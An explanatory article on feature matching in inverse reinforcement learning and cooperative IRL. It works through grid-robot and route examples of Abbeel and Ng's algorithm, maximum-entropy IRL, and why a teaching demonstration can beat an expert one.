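# Feature Matching for Reward Inference in Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning

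## Learning a reward from a person who can teach it

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a game in which a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows at the start. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, which is how to get a machine to do what people want when nobody can write down exactly what that is. Both players receive the human's reward, but the robot has to infer how that reward is calculated, largely from what the human does. The human can therefore benefit from teaching the robot. Later papers, including *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), mostly call the model an assistance game.

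Feature matching is one way for the robot to infer the reward when it is a weighted sum of measurable properties of the world, called features. The robot adds up how much of each feature the human's behaviour collects, then looks for weights under which its own behaviour would collect the same amounts. A human who knows that the robot learns this way can choose a demonstration that helps it find the right weights, which may not be the demonstration that earns the most reward.

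### A robot on a grid

One example is a small wheeled robot on a floor divided into square cells. At each time step, it moves one cell north, south, east or west, or stays where it is. The floor has three landmarks (a charging dock, a doorway and a staircase), and some are better to be near than others.

The usual model for a problem like this is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (here, the cell the robot occupies), a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R that gives each state a number, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The probabilities account for accidents, such as a wheel slipping so that a move north takes the robot east. The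 discount factor reduces the value of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now.

A policy π gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every state. Running a policy once produces a trajectory τ, which is the resulting sequence of states and actions. The value of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards along its trajectories, averaged over all chance events, and an optimal policy has the highest possible value. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good policy given a reward function.

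Somebody has to supply the reward function, and this is often the hard part. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, which involves trading off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a mild preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither felt able to state these trade-offs as numbers. A badly specified reward can also lead to unwanted behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recall a textbook example in which a vacuum cleaner earns reward for each bit of dirt it picks up, so its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again.

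### Inferring the reward from behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. For example, if a person steers the robot straight to the dock and parks it there, the robot can infer that being near the dock has a high reward.

Ng and Russell named degeneracy as the central difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every behaviour optimal. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) points out that rescaling a reward never changes the best policy. Other differences do change it, but perhaps only in states that the demonstrator never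 visited. If the demonstrator never went near a staircase, a robot can't tell whether the stairs are mildly pleasant or a disaster, and it will find out only when someone puts it next to them.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the standard set-up also assumes that the robot only watches and that the human acts as an expert would alone, ignoring the robot's need to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use making coffee to illustrate what this leaves out. Someone who just makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher of how to make it. A person who wanted the robot to learn would show it where the spare beans are and what to do when someone leaves the pot on the hotplate, and the robot might ask about an unfamiliar button or make a bad cup under supervision. None of this is efficient,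 so an algorithm that expects efficient behaviour will misinterpret it or be unable to use it.

The coffee example also illustrates a simpler problem. A robot that infers a person's morning reward function and adopts it as its own will try to get coffee for itself, when the person wants it to make coffee for them. The robot's objective therefore has to be the human's reward from the start, and the robot only has to learn what that reward is.

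### The cooperative game

The definition of CIRL includes both fixes. CIRL is a game between a human H and a robot R, each with their own set of actions. It has states and transition probabilities, as in an MDP, except that the next state depends on both players' actions. The reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) takes the state, the two actions and the reward parameters θ, which are a list of numbers. The last two parts of the definition are a discount factor and a distribution P₀ over starting states and values of θ.

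The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀, so the robot starts with a sensible prior and the human knows that prior. At every step, both players observe the state, choose actions, and then observe each other's choice. Both receive the same reward. The robot's policy can use the history of states and actions but not the rewards, because otherwise the robot could infer θ directly from its rewards.

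Teaching and learning arise from the shared payoff, although the definition mentions neither. The human gets more reward when the robot acts well, which it does when it knows θ. An earlier model, the hidden-goal MDP of Fern and colleagues, also had a helper who was unsure of someone's goal, but it treated the person as part of the environment, with fixed habits and therefore no incentive to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues insist on this difference, and the rest of the theory depends on it.

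A solution to the game is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected value. It serves as a benchmark because it is the best the two could do if they agreed on a joint plan before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan.

### What the robot has to remember

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this game always has an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's actions depend only on the current state and its belief, meaning the probability it assigns to each possible θ. The robot therefore doesn't need its entire history of observations to act well. The human's actions depend on the state, the robot's belief and θ.

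The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule. After the human takes action a in state s, the robot multiplies the old probability of each θ by the probability that a human with that θ would have taken a, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. In a kitchen game from Malik and colleagues, the human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or a tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes), and the robot starts at even odds. Suppose the robot assumes that the human picks at random among the kinds of ingredient the recipe calls for. If the human reaches for tomatoes, the goal must be soup. A human reaches for meat with probability 1/2 if the goal is a sandwich and 1/3 if it is soup, so seeing this raises the robot's belief in the sandwich from 50% to 60%. Now suppose that soup-makers always start with the tomatoes because this is informative, and that the robot knows it. Reaching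 for meat first then proves that the human wants a sandwich. What the robot learns from an action therefore depends on the policy it attributes to the human, and much of the trouble with teaching robots comes from attributing the wrong one.

The proof that the belief suffices reduces the two-player problem to a single-agent one. The single agent is a coordinator who sees everything that both players can see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each possible value of θ. Since θ is the only thing the human knows and the robot doesn't, these instructions cover everything the pair could do. The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model for a single agent who cannot see the whole state. Its hidden states are pairs of a world state and a value of θ, so a hundred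 cells and ten candidate values of θ make a thousand hidden states.

This substantially reduces the computation needed. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) studies general cooperative games in which each player has private observations. It proves that no algorithm can solve such games in polynomial time, even with two players. The worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time. By comparison, a finite-horizon POMDP takes exponential time, and an ordinary MDP, where the agent sees everything, takes polynomial time.

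The number of options the coordinator must consider still grows exponentially with the number of candidate values of θ. It has to choose among all possible rules for the human, and with |Θ| candidates there are |A^H|^|Θ| of them, times |A^R| actions for the robot. With five actions each and ten candidates, that is about 49 million possible orders at each step. Malik and colleagues later removed the exponential factor, but planning over beliefs still takes a lot of computation. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes exact solution during live interaction as intractable in general, and solves only a special class of games. Even very short games are hard. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated play in which each round is one human action and one robot reply. It proves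 that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best pair's reward unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most researchers believe they are not. Approximate methods can handle much larger problems, and Laidlaw and colleagues applied them to a building game with more than 10^400 possible goals.

### Demonstrate first, deploy later

The full CIRL game lets the human and robot act together indefinitely. Much practical robot learning is simpler because a person shows the robot what to do and then leaves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expressed this setting, called apprenticeship learning, as a special case of CIRL with two phases. The human and robot take turns in the learning phase, and then the robot acts alone in the deployment phase, using what it has learned.

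On the grid, the human might steer the robot by remote control for the first half of the time, starting from the middle of the floor. The robot then starts from a random cell and drives itself for the second half. The reward from both halves counts. A human who steers only to collect as much reward as possible during the first half gives what researchers call an expert demonstration. One who chooses the route partly for what the robot will infer from it gives an instructive demonstration.

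In this setting, classical IRL is the robot's best response to a human who gives expert demonstrations, but such demonstrations are generally not the human's best response to a robot that uses IRL.

### Linear rewards and feature expectations

To compute a good demonstration exactly, the human would have to plan over combinations of world state, θ and the robot's belief. The belief is the awkward part. If each of three weights can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, it is a probability distribution over a cube, and every candidate route leads to a different one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out the answer exhaustively for a toy problem with one human move and one robot move. For anything larger they narrowed the class of rewards, to those that are linear in known features:

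R(s) = θ·φ(s)

Here φ(s) is a list of numbers that describe the state, and the dot product multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. On the grid, φ(s) could hold the robot's closeness to the dock, the doorway and the staircase, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Both players know the features, but only the human knows the reward weights θ. Suppose the weights are (1, 0.5, −1), so closeness to the doorway is rewarded half as much as closeness to the dock, and closeness to the staircase is penalized as much as closeness to the dock is rewarded. A cell with features (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) then has a reward of 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.5.

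The same sum works for whole trajectories. Suppose the robot passes through three cells with features (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.2, 0). Adding these gives the trajectory's feature counts, φ(τ) = (1.6, 0.6, 0.3), and the total reward without discounting is θ·φ(τ) = 1.6 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 1.6. We can compute this total from the feature counts without knowing which cells the robot visited or in what order.

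A policy produces many possible trajectories, so one takes the average. The feature expectations μ(π) of a policy π are the discounted feature counts it produces on average. Abbeel and Ng showed in three lines that they fix the policy's value, where E stands for the average over trajectories and the sum runs over time steps t:

value of π = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ) ]

= E[ Σ γᵗ θ·φ(sₜ) ]

= θ·E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = θ·μ(π)

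The first line defines value. The second substitutes the linear reward. The third moves θ outside the average, which is valid because the weights are the same at every step and in every run.

Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have equal value *whatever θ is*, so a robot that matches the human's feature expectations will earn exactly the same reward as the human without knowing or inferring the weights. Conversely, if two policies have equal value under every possible θ, their feature expectations must be equal. To check this, set one weight to 1 and the others to 0, for each feature in turn. Equal value under a single θ does not imply that their feature expectations are equal. For example, a trajectory with counts (1.1, 1.6, 0.3) also earns 1.6 under the weights above, but if the person is indifferent to the doorway, it earns 0.8 while the first trajectory earns 1.3.

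Linearity also simplifies the deployment phase. The robot is still unsure of θ but can no longer learn about it, so it should choose the policy with the highest expected value under its belief. Since a policy's value is θ·μ(π), its expected value is the dot product of the mean θ and μ(π), and the robot can act as though the mean θ were the true one.

Most importantly for the human, a robot that learns by matching features responds only to a demonstration's feature counts. The human therefore has to steer three numbers instead of a distribution over a cube, which makes it feasible to compute an instructive demonstration, at least approximately, on a grid of any size. This approach assumes that what the person cares about is a weighted sum of things the robot already measures, which could easily be false.

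Feature expectations also depend on the environment and the starting point. If the human started in the middle of the floor and the robot starts in a corner by the stairs, the robot may be unable to match the human's totals, or matching them may no longer be the best it can do. The robot therefore needs the weights, which IRL has trouble identifying.

This leaves three questions. How does a robot choose a particular θ from observed feature counts when many would fit? Which route should a human demonstrate to a robot that learns this way, given that the demonstration also earns reward? When the features match, how much has the robot learned about the true reward?

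## How a robot infers a reward by matching feature expectations

The earliest feature-matching algorithm, by Abbeel and Ng, searches for a policy whose feature expectations match the human's. It uses the reward weights θ only to find that policy, and does not identify which of the many possible θ is the true one. Maximum-entropy IRL, published four years later, gives the robot an estimate of θ and a prediction of how a person with any given θ would behave. A human who wants to teach the robot needs that prediction to choose a demonstration.

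To compare the methods, suppose the robot on the grid can take only three routes, and the only features are closeness to the dock and closeness to the doorway. The feature counts of the routes are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). The person likes the dock and is indifferent to the doorway, with true weights θ = (0.5, 0), so the routes earn 1, 0.5 and 0. There is no discounting, and the wheels never slip.

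### Abbeel and Ng's loop

Abbeel and Ng assume that the robot knows the features and the transition probabilities, and can compute the best policy for any given reward. The robot first estimates the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging the discounted feature counts of the demonstrations. Then it runs a loop:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest possible margin t.
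3. If t is no more than a tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

In step 2, the inverse reinforcement learning step, the robot guesses what reward the expert might be maximizing, given that the expert didn't behave like any policy on the list. In step 4, the robot works out how someone maximizing that reward would behave.

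Suppose the person's demonstration has feature expectations (2, 0) and the robot's first policy has (0, 2). The difference is (2, −2), so the weights that best separate the two are about (0.71, −0.71). The best route under these weights has feature expectations (2, 0), which leaves no margin, so the loop stops. The robot now drives exactly like the person, but its weights penalize the doorway even though the person is indifferent to it.

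If the person demonstrates (1, 1) instead, the first guess is the same and the robot again adds (2, 0) to its list. The person's feature expectations now lie halfway between (0, 2) and (2, 0), and no weights score them above both, so the loop stops without finding a matching policy. Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to finish. Someone can pick an acceptable policy from the list, or the robot can mix policies by choosing one at random at the start of each run and following it throughout. A fair coin flip between (0, 2) and (2, 0) gives feature expectations of (1, 1). With k features, a mixture never needs more than k + 1 policies.

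Step 2 requires a solver for quadratic programs, and Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version without one. The robot keeps track of a single point μ̄, the feature expectations of its current mixture, and uses μ_E − μ̄ as the weights. After computing the best policy for these weights, with feature expectations μ, it moves μ̄ to the point nearest to μ_E on the line through μ̄ and μ:

new μ̄ = μ̄ + c(μ − μ̄), where c = (μ − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ − μ̄‖²

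The fraction c is the probability of using the new policy in the mixture. In the (1, 1) example, μ̄ = (0, 2) and μ = (2, 0), so c = 4/8 = 1/2, and the method arrives at the fair coin flip in one step. This projection method converged slightly faster than the original in Abbeel and Ng's tests.

### What the algorithm guarantees

An exact match of feature expectations gives equal value under every θ. Abbeel and Ng extend this to approximate matches. They assume that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, which means that the vector θ also has length at most 1. If the robot's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, then

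|θ·μ(π) − θ·μ_E| = |θ·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which states that a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. A feature gap of ε therefore reduces the value by at most ε, whatever the person wants.

The loop also has to end. Abbeel and Ng prove that while the gap exceeds ε, each round shrinks it by at least a fixed factor, so the number of rounds is at most of the order of

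k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(k/(ε(1−γ)))

When features lie between 0 and 1, total reward can't exceed 1/(1−γ), so ε(1−γ) is the tolerance as a share of the largest possible total. With ten features and a tolerance of 10%, the argument in the proof guarantees that the algorithm stops within about 7,000 rounds. This bound is very pessimistic, and Abbeel and Ng ran their driving experiments for only 30 rounds.

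The robot must also estimate μ_E from a finite number m of demonstrations. To be within ε of the expert's value with probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices that

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

The proof allows half of the tolerance ε for error from the algorithm and half for sampling error. To keep the sampling error of the whole vector within ε/2, the robot must estimate each of the k feature expectations to within ε/(2√k). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to be from its true mean, and applying it to all k features at once gives the bound.

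For k = 10, ε(1−γ) = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 20/0.01 × log 400, or 2,000 × 5.99, which is about 12,000 trajectories, far more than anyone would demonstrate by steering a robot across a room. Halving the tolerance quadruples that number, while increasing the confidence by lowering δ to 0.005 raises it only to about 16,600.

In practice, far fewer demonstrations were enough. Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on a 128-by-128 grid with 64 features, one for each block of 16 by 16 cells, where 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. The algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while methods that copied the expert's actions directly needed many more. In a driving simulator, the algorithm needed only one two-minute demonstration to reproduce each of five driving styles, including one that consisted of hitting as many cars as possible. The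 bound also assumes that demonstrations are random samples of the expert's usual behaviour, so a person who chooses demonstrations for what they teach might need even fewer.

These guarantees all concern performance. Abbeel and Ng say the algorithm may never recover the true reward, and their driving results show how this can happen. In the "nice" style, the driver preferred the right lane to the middle and the middle to the left. The learned weights were 0.0318 for the right lane, 0.0078 for the middle and 0.0077 for the left, so they barely reflected the second preference. The resulting policy still spent about as much time in each lane as the driver had. But if the right lane were closed, these weights would give the car almost no reason to choose the middle lane over the left.

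### Beating the expert

A robot that matches a bad driver's feature expectations drives as badly as the driver. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, avoid this by assuming that the robot knows the sign of every weight, meaning whether more of each feature is good or bad. They flip the sign of the bad features so that all the weights are non-negative, then scale the weights to sum to 1.

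They then set up a zero-sum game. The robot picks a policy, possibly a mixture, and an imaginary opponent picks the weights that make this policy look worst compared with the expert. The robot wants the policy that maximizes

min over θ of [θ·μ(π) − θ·μ_E]

The best achievable result is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it makes no difference which player moves first. If the opponent moves first, the robot can compute the best policy for the weights the opponent chose, and the expert can't do better.

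The result can also be positive. Say the example has a fourth route, with counts (1.5, 1.5), and the person demonstrates (1, 1). The new route collects more of both features and beats the demonstration by 0.5 under any allowed weights, so Syed and Schapire's robot takes it. Abbeel and Ng's loop, starting from (0, 2), would still choose between the two outer routes by coin flip and earn what the person earned. The improvement depends on the assumed signs of the weights being right. If the person actually dislikes the doorway, with weights of (0.2, −0.8), the fourth route earns −0.9 and the demonstration −0.6.

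To solve the game, the robot starts with equal weights and computes the best policy for them. It then lowers the weights of features on which this policy does well compared with the expert, so that features on which it lags count for relatively more, and repeats the process. At the end, the robot picks at random among all the policies it computed. The bound on the number of rounds grows with log k, where k is the number of features, while Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with k log k. For 1,000 features and a tolerance of 10%, this lowers the bound from over a million rounds to about 28,000, but for ten features the bound is no better.

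In a driving simulator, Syed and Schapire compared the two methods on an expert who drove slowly while trying to hit cars and leave the road. Abbeel and Ng's projection method reproduced the expert's 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. The game-theoretic method drove at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road. It did the same when it had no expert to watch, which suggests that the signs of the features mostly determined its behavior in this case.

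A robot that doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative. The opponent can then penalize a departure from the expert in either direction, so the robot goes back to imitating the expert. Whether or not the signs are known, the opponent's weights are a worst case, not an estimate of what the person wants. They don't help much when a robot has to use the reward in another environment, or when a human is trying to predict what the robot will conclude.

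### The maximum-entropy distribution

In the original three-route example, many kinds of behaviour have feature expectations of (1, 1), including always taking the middle route, flipping a coin between the outer two, and any mix of these. Abbeel and Ng's loop produced the coin flip, which never takes the middle route, the only one the person took.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives a general rule for choosing among these possibilities. Among the probability distributions over trajectories that match the observed features, the robot adopts the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out. Any other choice would favour some trajectories without support from the features. For an average of (1, 1), the rule gives each route a probability of one third.

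When actions have certain outcomes, the highest-entropy distribution always has the same form:

P(τ | θ) = exp(λ θ·φ(τ)) / Z(θ)

Here Z(θ) is the sum of exp(λ θ·φ(τ)) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and with λ = 1 each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. Ziebart and colleagues' formula omits λ, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

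Gleave and Toyer derive a closely related model by maximizing entropy under the constraint that the features match. The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each constraint, which penalizes failing to match that feature. These multipliers are the reward weights θ.

With the true weights (0.5, 0) and λ = 1, the three routes have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. Their exponentials are 2.718, 1.649 and 1, which sum to 5.367, so the probabilities are 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. The expected feature counts are

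φ_θ = 0.506 × (2, 0) + 0.307 × (1, 1) + 0.186 × (0, 2) ≈ (1.32, 0.68)

These target features are the average feature counts the robot expects from a person with these weights. No single route has these counts. The robot expects more closeness to the doorway than this person's best route provides because it expects the person to make mistakes.

### Fitting the weights

To infer θ, the robot looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most likely. With λ = 1, the log-probability of a demonstration is θ·φ(τ) − log Z(θ). The derivative of the first term with respect to θ is φ(τ), and that of log Z(θ) is the average of the feature counts under the robot's current model. The gradient is therefore

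observed features − expected features

The robot raises a feature's weight if the person collected more of that feature than the model predicts, and lowers it if the person collected less. The gradient of the log-likelihood is zero when the amounts collected match the predictions, so maximizing likelihood is the same as matching features. If actions have deterministic outcomes, every local maximum of the log-likelihood is also a global one, so a robot that keeps following the gradient won't get stuck on a bad answer.

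Suppose the robot watches the person many times and observes average feature counts of (1.32, 0.68). Starting from θ = (0, 0), it expects (1, 1), so the gradient is (0.32, −0.32), and it ends up at θ = (0.25, −0.25). The true weights were (0.5, 0). Both pairs of weights predict the same behaviour because every route here has counts that sum to 2, so adding the same number to both weights changes every route's reward equally. The robot can therefore learn only the difference between the weights from this data.

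A single demonstration of (2, 0) causes a different problem. The expected features are (1, 1) when the weights are equal, (1.85, 0.15) when they differ by 2, and (1.99, 0.01) when they differ by 5. They never reach (2, 0), because the other routes always have some probability. The gradient therefore never reaches zero, so the robot increases the difference between the weights without limit and approaches the conclusion, from one demonstration, that the person would never choose another route.

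A single demonstration of (1, 1), by contrast, gives finite weights. Any two equal weights predict exactly (1, 1), so the robot keeps the equal weights it started with. It infers that the person likes the dock and the doorway equally, which is also wrong, but more data can easily correct this mistake.

A prior on the weights keeps them finite. If the robot starts with a standard normal prior on each weight, a demonstration of (2, 0) moves its estimate to θ ≈ (0.46, −0.46). It then expects features of (1.54, 0.46), a deliberately imperfect match. Ziebart and colleagues justify a similar approach by citing Dudík and Schapire's result that allowing for error in the observed averages has the same effect as penalizing the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If the robot allows each observed count to be off by 0.1, it stops adjusting the weights when they differ by about 2.4.

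### How careful the robot assumes the person to be

The optimality parameter λ sets how closely behaviour follows reward. The table shows what the robot expects from a person with weights (0.5, 0) under four values of λ.

| λ | Probability of (2, 0) | Probability of (1, 1) | Probability of (0, 2) | Expected features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | (1.32, 0.68) |
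| 4 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | (1.85, 0.15) |
| ∞ | 1 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) |

The robot can't learn λ from these demonstrations, because λ and θ appear only as a product. It therefore can't distinguish a careless person with strong preferences from a careful person with weak ones. For example, an average of (1.32, 0.68) fits a person with λ = 1 whose weights differ by 0.5 and a person with λ = 4 whose weights differ by 0.125 equally well.

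If the robot can choose weights of any size, λ doesn't affect its predictions, because doubling λ just halves the fitted weights. But λ matters when something else fixes the scale, such as a prior or a short list of candidate rewards. It also matters to a teacher, who knows θ and wants to know what the robot expects to see. For the same person, that expectation ranges from (1, 1) to (2, 0) depending on λ. Whoever chooses λ is making an assumption about people.

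As Gleave and Toyer note, a finite λ gives every possible demonstration some probability, even one that isn't optimal under any interesting reward, so the robot can treat odd behaviour as a mistake. With λ = ∞, one mistake by a person who likes the dock would permanently rule out the true weights.

### Counting without listing every trajectory

To compute the gradient, the robot needs the expected features, which are an average over all possible trajectories. With five actions and 20 time steps, there are about 95 trillion action sequences. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by making two passes over the states.

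The backward pass starts at the end and gives each state a number Z, the total of exp(reward) over all the ways to continue from there. A state's Z is the sum of its actions' contributions, and each action's probability is its share of that sum. The forward pass then starts from the initial state and uses these probabilities to compute how often the robot should expect to see each state. Weighting each state's features by this frequency and summing over states gives the expected features. The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of time steps instead of exponentially.

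Suppose the first fork on the floor leads to either the (2, 0) route or a corridor that later splits into the (1, 1) and (0, 2) routes. With λ = 1, the backward pass gives Z = 1.649 + 1 = 2.649 at the second fork and Z = 2.718 + 2.649 = 5.367 at the first. In the forward pass, the person enters the corridor with probability 2.649/5.367 = 0.494 and then picks (1, 1) with probability 1.649/2.649 = 0.622. The (1, 1) route therefore has probability 0.494 × 0.622 = 0.307, the same as before.

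An earlier model assumes that at each fork people compare only the best outcome each action leads to. In this layout it gives (2, 0) a probability of 0.62 instead of 0.51, because it does not account for the corridor leading to two routes. Moving the forks would change its predictions even if the routes and their rewards stayed the same.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a road network with over 300,000 segments. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of each road type and the number of turns of each kind, and tested on 7,403 trips. On average, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 77.3% for the fork-by-fork model and 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. The gains were statistically significant but small, and the drivers evidently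 took fast roads most of the time.

### When actions have uncertain outcomes

The road network involved no chance events, such as slipping wheels. For environments that do, Ziebart and colleagues multiply exp(reward) by the probability of the chance events along the trajectory. Gleave and Toyer show that this makes the model risk-seeking, because it treats good luck as something a person can choose. Suppose a safe route has a reward of 0, and a shortcut has a reward of 10 with probability 1% and −10 otherwise. The shortcut's lucky outcome has a weight of 0.01 × e¹⁰ ≈ 220, compared with 1 for the safe route, so the model predicts that people will take the shortcut over 99% of the time, even though its average reward is −9.8.

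Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Ziebart introduced in 2010 with some of the same colleagues, fixes this by counting only the randomness in the person's own choices. The robot computes

Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s) + γ × (average of V over possible next states)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

and expects action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). These are the usual equations for finding an optimal policy, except that a soft maximum replaces the hard one. The averaging over luck now happens before the exponential, so the model expects about one person in 18,000 to take the shortcut. The gradient is still observed minus expected features. Gleave and Toyer also show that the likelihood version works with non-linear rewards, such as neural networks, although the feature-matching justification no longer applies.

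Chance also affects the two passes. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) found that the published algorithm only approximates the expected features, and that most online implementations had copied this approximation. Ziebart confirmed to them that the algorithm is approximate. Their exact version is about as fast and learned better rewards in their experiments.

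### Feature matching in 2026

These methods are still standard. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook developed from a Stanford course, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) teach Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and maximum-entropy IRL among their main examples of inverse reinforcement learning. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) extend the maximum-entropy method to very large populations in which each agent responds to the crowd's behaviour. The inferred policy must match the expert's long-run average features and keep the crowd's distribution over states unchanged. For linear rewards, they prove that simple gradient descent finds the solution.

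*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) describes a method that matches features without inferring a reward. It adjusts the policy directly to bring its expected features closer to the expert's, and it learns the features at the same time, so they don't have to be chosen by hand. However, it produces no explicit θ for a person to inspect.

Researchers now also apply feature matching to language models, where a trajectory is a prompt and a response. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to train on demonstrations, teaches a model to predict the demonstrator's text one token (roughly, a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) instead match statistics of whole responses generated by the model to those of the demonstrations. On coding and translation tasks, their method was more accurate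 than supervised fine-tuning and as accurate as reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) stays closer to the original idea. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal describe each response by eight features, including scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, its mix of topics and its length. They train a simple classifier on these features, their squares and their pairwise products to tell demonstrations from the model's own responses. They reward the model for responses that the classifier labels as demonstrations, and they retrain the classifier as the model changes.

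The experiment started with a small model that had already had supervised fine-tuning on 4,000 demonstrations. Another AI system preferred this model's responses to the original model's in 79.0% of comparisons that weren't ties. Adding the classifier's reward raised this to 85.8%. Rewarding the model directly for high helpfulness and harmlessness scores lowered it to 73.8%, so matching the demonstrations' level of each feature worked better than maximizing it. The classifier's coefficients are easy to read, but they describe how the demonstrations differ from the model's current responses. If the two matched completely, the classifier couldn't distinguish them and would give every response the same reward, whatever the demonstrators cared about.

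## Why optimal behaviour is not the best demonstration

Reward counts both during the demonstration and afterwards, so the person can increase the total by giving up a little reward while demonstrating if the robot then makes better choices on its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this can happen even when the robot assumes it is watching an expert. Their argument starts from the end of the game, with what the robot does after the demonstration.

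### Acting on the average reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in the deployment phase, the robot should act as though the true θ were the mean of its belief. Only the mean matters, because a policy's value is linear in θ.

The theorem extends a result from *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), which showed how to combine prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. In the general version, the robot maximizes the mean reward function, which isn't always the reward function for the mean θ. Suppose a paperclip is worth θ², and θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The paperclip is worth 0.5 on average, but a robot that used the mean θ would value it at 0.25 and prefer a staple worth 0.3. With linear rewards the two calculations agree, so the robot needs only one number per feature.

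### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the theory with a game about office supplies. The person moves once and then the robot moves once. The person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, so p paperclips and q staples earn

θp + (1 − θ)q

Only the person knows θ, and the robot initially treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) retells the game with prices in cents and says in a note that the numbers are there "just to make the game interesting".

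Without a demonstration, the robot's mean θ is 0.5, so it makes 50 of each item. It expects a reward of 50 from this, compared with 45 from making 90 of either item alone. A robot that was certain that θ = 0.5 would do the same. The two robots would differ only if they could still learn. Learning θ exactly would raise the uncertain robot's average reward from 50 to 67.8, while the certain one would gain nothing. The mean is therefore enough in the deployment phase, when the robot can no longer learn, but not before it.

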